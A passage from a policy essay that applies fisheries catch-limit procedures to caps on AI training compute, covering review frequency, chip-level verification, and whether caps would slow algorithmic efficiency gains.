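Developers could also split a run across many clusters that are each too small for inspectors to monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. No fisheries procedure deals with this kind of splitting, but it makes the exceptional circumstances clause more valuable, because the clause lets the regulator act when developers find a route nobody simulated.

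### Yearly reviews are too slow

A fish stock that shrinks by 20% in a year is in serious trouble. Growth in A of 6-fold a year is eight times as fast on a log scale, so a training cap would need a review every six or seven weeks to match a yearly review of that stock. Quarterly updates would be too slow by this standard. The nearest model is a fishery for anchovy or sprat, in which managers rely on the latest survey. Long averages and limits on yearly cuts suit slower-growing species and don't carry over to training caps.

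The pace may increase further. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly produced by AI, could come as early as 2027.

A falling cap can also become impossible to enforce. At the speed that the MIRI draft assumes, one H100 chip performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and follows L/A falls below one chip's yearly output after about two years if progress is 6-fold per year, or a little over three years if it is 3-fold. Inspectors would then have to account for individual chips. Barnett expects compute-based regulation to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

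For the same reason, backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. If training a leading model takes 10^26 FLOP today and progress is 6-fold a year, matching that model will take 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half years. Better estimates of A can help predict when this will happen but can't prevent it. The MIRI draft's ban on research that raises A is meant to prevent it, but compliance would be hard to verify.

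### Chips are easier to count than fish

The differences that help a regulator concern training FLOP, the counterpart of the catch. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power and that a small number of factories make almost all advanced AI chips. Only a few companies train leading models, whereas a fishery may have thousands of boats. A developer can also estimate the size of a training run before starting it, while a skipper doesn't know the catch until the net comes up.

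Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could use this. They would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. The operator would record what the chips did, and a verifier could rerun some of the declared work to check it. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

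Verification gets harder as the cap falls. To rule out a single run of 10^24 FLOP, a centre with 10,000 H100s would have to account for at least 96% of its chip-hours in a month. If the cap were cut to a sixth to offset a year of 6-fold algorithmic progress, the required share would be 99.4%. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible with enough political will, but most of their methods need years of research first, and rerunning work to check it requires a computing facility that both governments trust.

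Because of these advantages, the fisheries procedures for monitoring a catch and stopping it at the limit should work better for training compute. Logs can cover every training run, whereas observers often cover only a fraction of fishing trips. But even a perfect count of FLOP does not reduce the uncertainty in L.

### Would a cap slow the growth of efficiency?

Researchers need computing power to test new training methods, so a cap might slow the growth of A. The regulator could then lower the cap more gradually.

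*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first empirical study of how much compute algorithmic innovation has needed. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models behind them. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and recorded the hardware's capacity, where the paper gave enough detail. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP, though some methods of this kind need many chips for a short test.

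Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations would have fallen within various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have excluded only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, the compute that innovations require has grown 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that took almost none. If that continues, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028. The next table works back from that figure and compares the results with a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 and follows L/A.

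| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median innovation (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Cap at 3-fold progress | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Cap at 6-fold progress | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

A falling cap might therefore begin to restrict research within a year or two, even though the fixed caps in the study would have blocked little. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the study counts all the experiments in a paper together, while a cap on each run would let researchers do many smaller ones. The researchers also had plenty of compute at the time and could have used less if they had to. But the study could also understate the effect, because it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of confirming that a method holds up at scale. It covers only pretraining methods that open models used, so it misses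 those that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

It also gives every innovation equal weight. The transformer took relatively little compute to develop, but it produced most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. They estimate that its advantage over LSTMs was 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. A tight cap would probably not have prevented its discovery, but would have prevented developers from getting most of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may overlook a method whose advantage appears only in large runs, and they conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. This is compatible with Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that restricting hardware can't stop progress altogether, because some gains don't depend on scale.

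Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the link directly. In the long run,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of X,

where X is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Halving the growth of X halves the growth of A. If X stopped growing altogether, progress would gradually fade. With β at 1 and A growing 3.5-fold a year at the start, which is their estimate, A would reach 4.8 after three years instead of 43.

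The model assumes that compute is the only input to research, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips. A cap on each training run doesn't limit X, because a company could use its spare chips for more small experiments. In this model, only a cap on a company's total research compute would reliably slow A.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects that holding the size of training runs constant would have only a small effect. In an example with invented numbers, a year's new methods give a 3.3-fold gain if runs triple in size and a 2.5-fold gain if they stay the same size. But a training cap would make runs smaller every year, so more of the gain would be lost.

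A regulator shouldn't build a slowdown in the growth of A into the formula in advance. If a cap slows that growth, regular measurements will show it, and the cap will then fall more slowly. If developers respond by finding methods that work well in small runs, which Barnett considers plausible, the measurements will show that too.

### The case against using the precedent

Fisheries procedures came from trial and error. Scientists learned how large their errors were from repeated assessments. Managers learned from Northeast Arctic cod that a 20% limit on cuts was dangerous, and the stock survived the mistake. Regulators setting a training cap may not be able to learn this way, because one serious error could be permanent. Careful calculations could also make a limit look more reliable than it is when it began as a guess about L. An opponent of the precedent could reasonably conclude that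 a government worried about catastrophe should prohibit all training runs above a level chosen for safety, without claiming that the level rests on an estimate.

An outright prohibition still needs a numerical limit, however, and that limit becomes looser every year. Somebody has to decide when and how much to lower it, on what evidence, and what happens when governments disagree. In the small simulation described earlier, measuring A every year kept the error from compounding. That result doesn't depend on fish recovering, on a long record of past errors, or on L being correct. The argument applies only once a government has decided to have a cap and gives no reason to adopt one.

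The objection rules out applying the numbers that fisheries use to training compute, including a sigma of 0.36, a P* of 0.40 and a benchmark review every few years. It also rules out any procedure that relies on repairing an overshoot later. It doesn't affect compulsory records, repeated measurement by a fixed method, a formula with a default for missing data, or a ceiling that governments can't raise, because none of these depends on regrowth or a known danger level. Regulators can still use simulation to reject bad rules. The uncertainty buffer still works for errors in A, but the regulator has to choose sigma largely by judgement.
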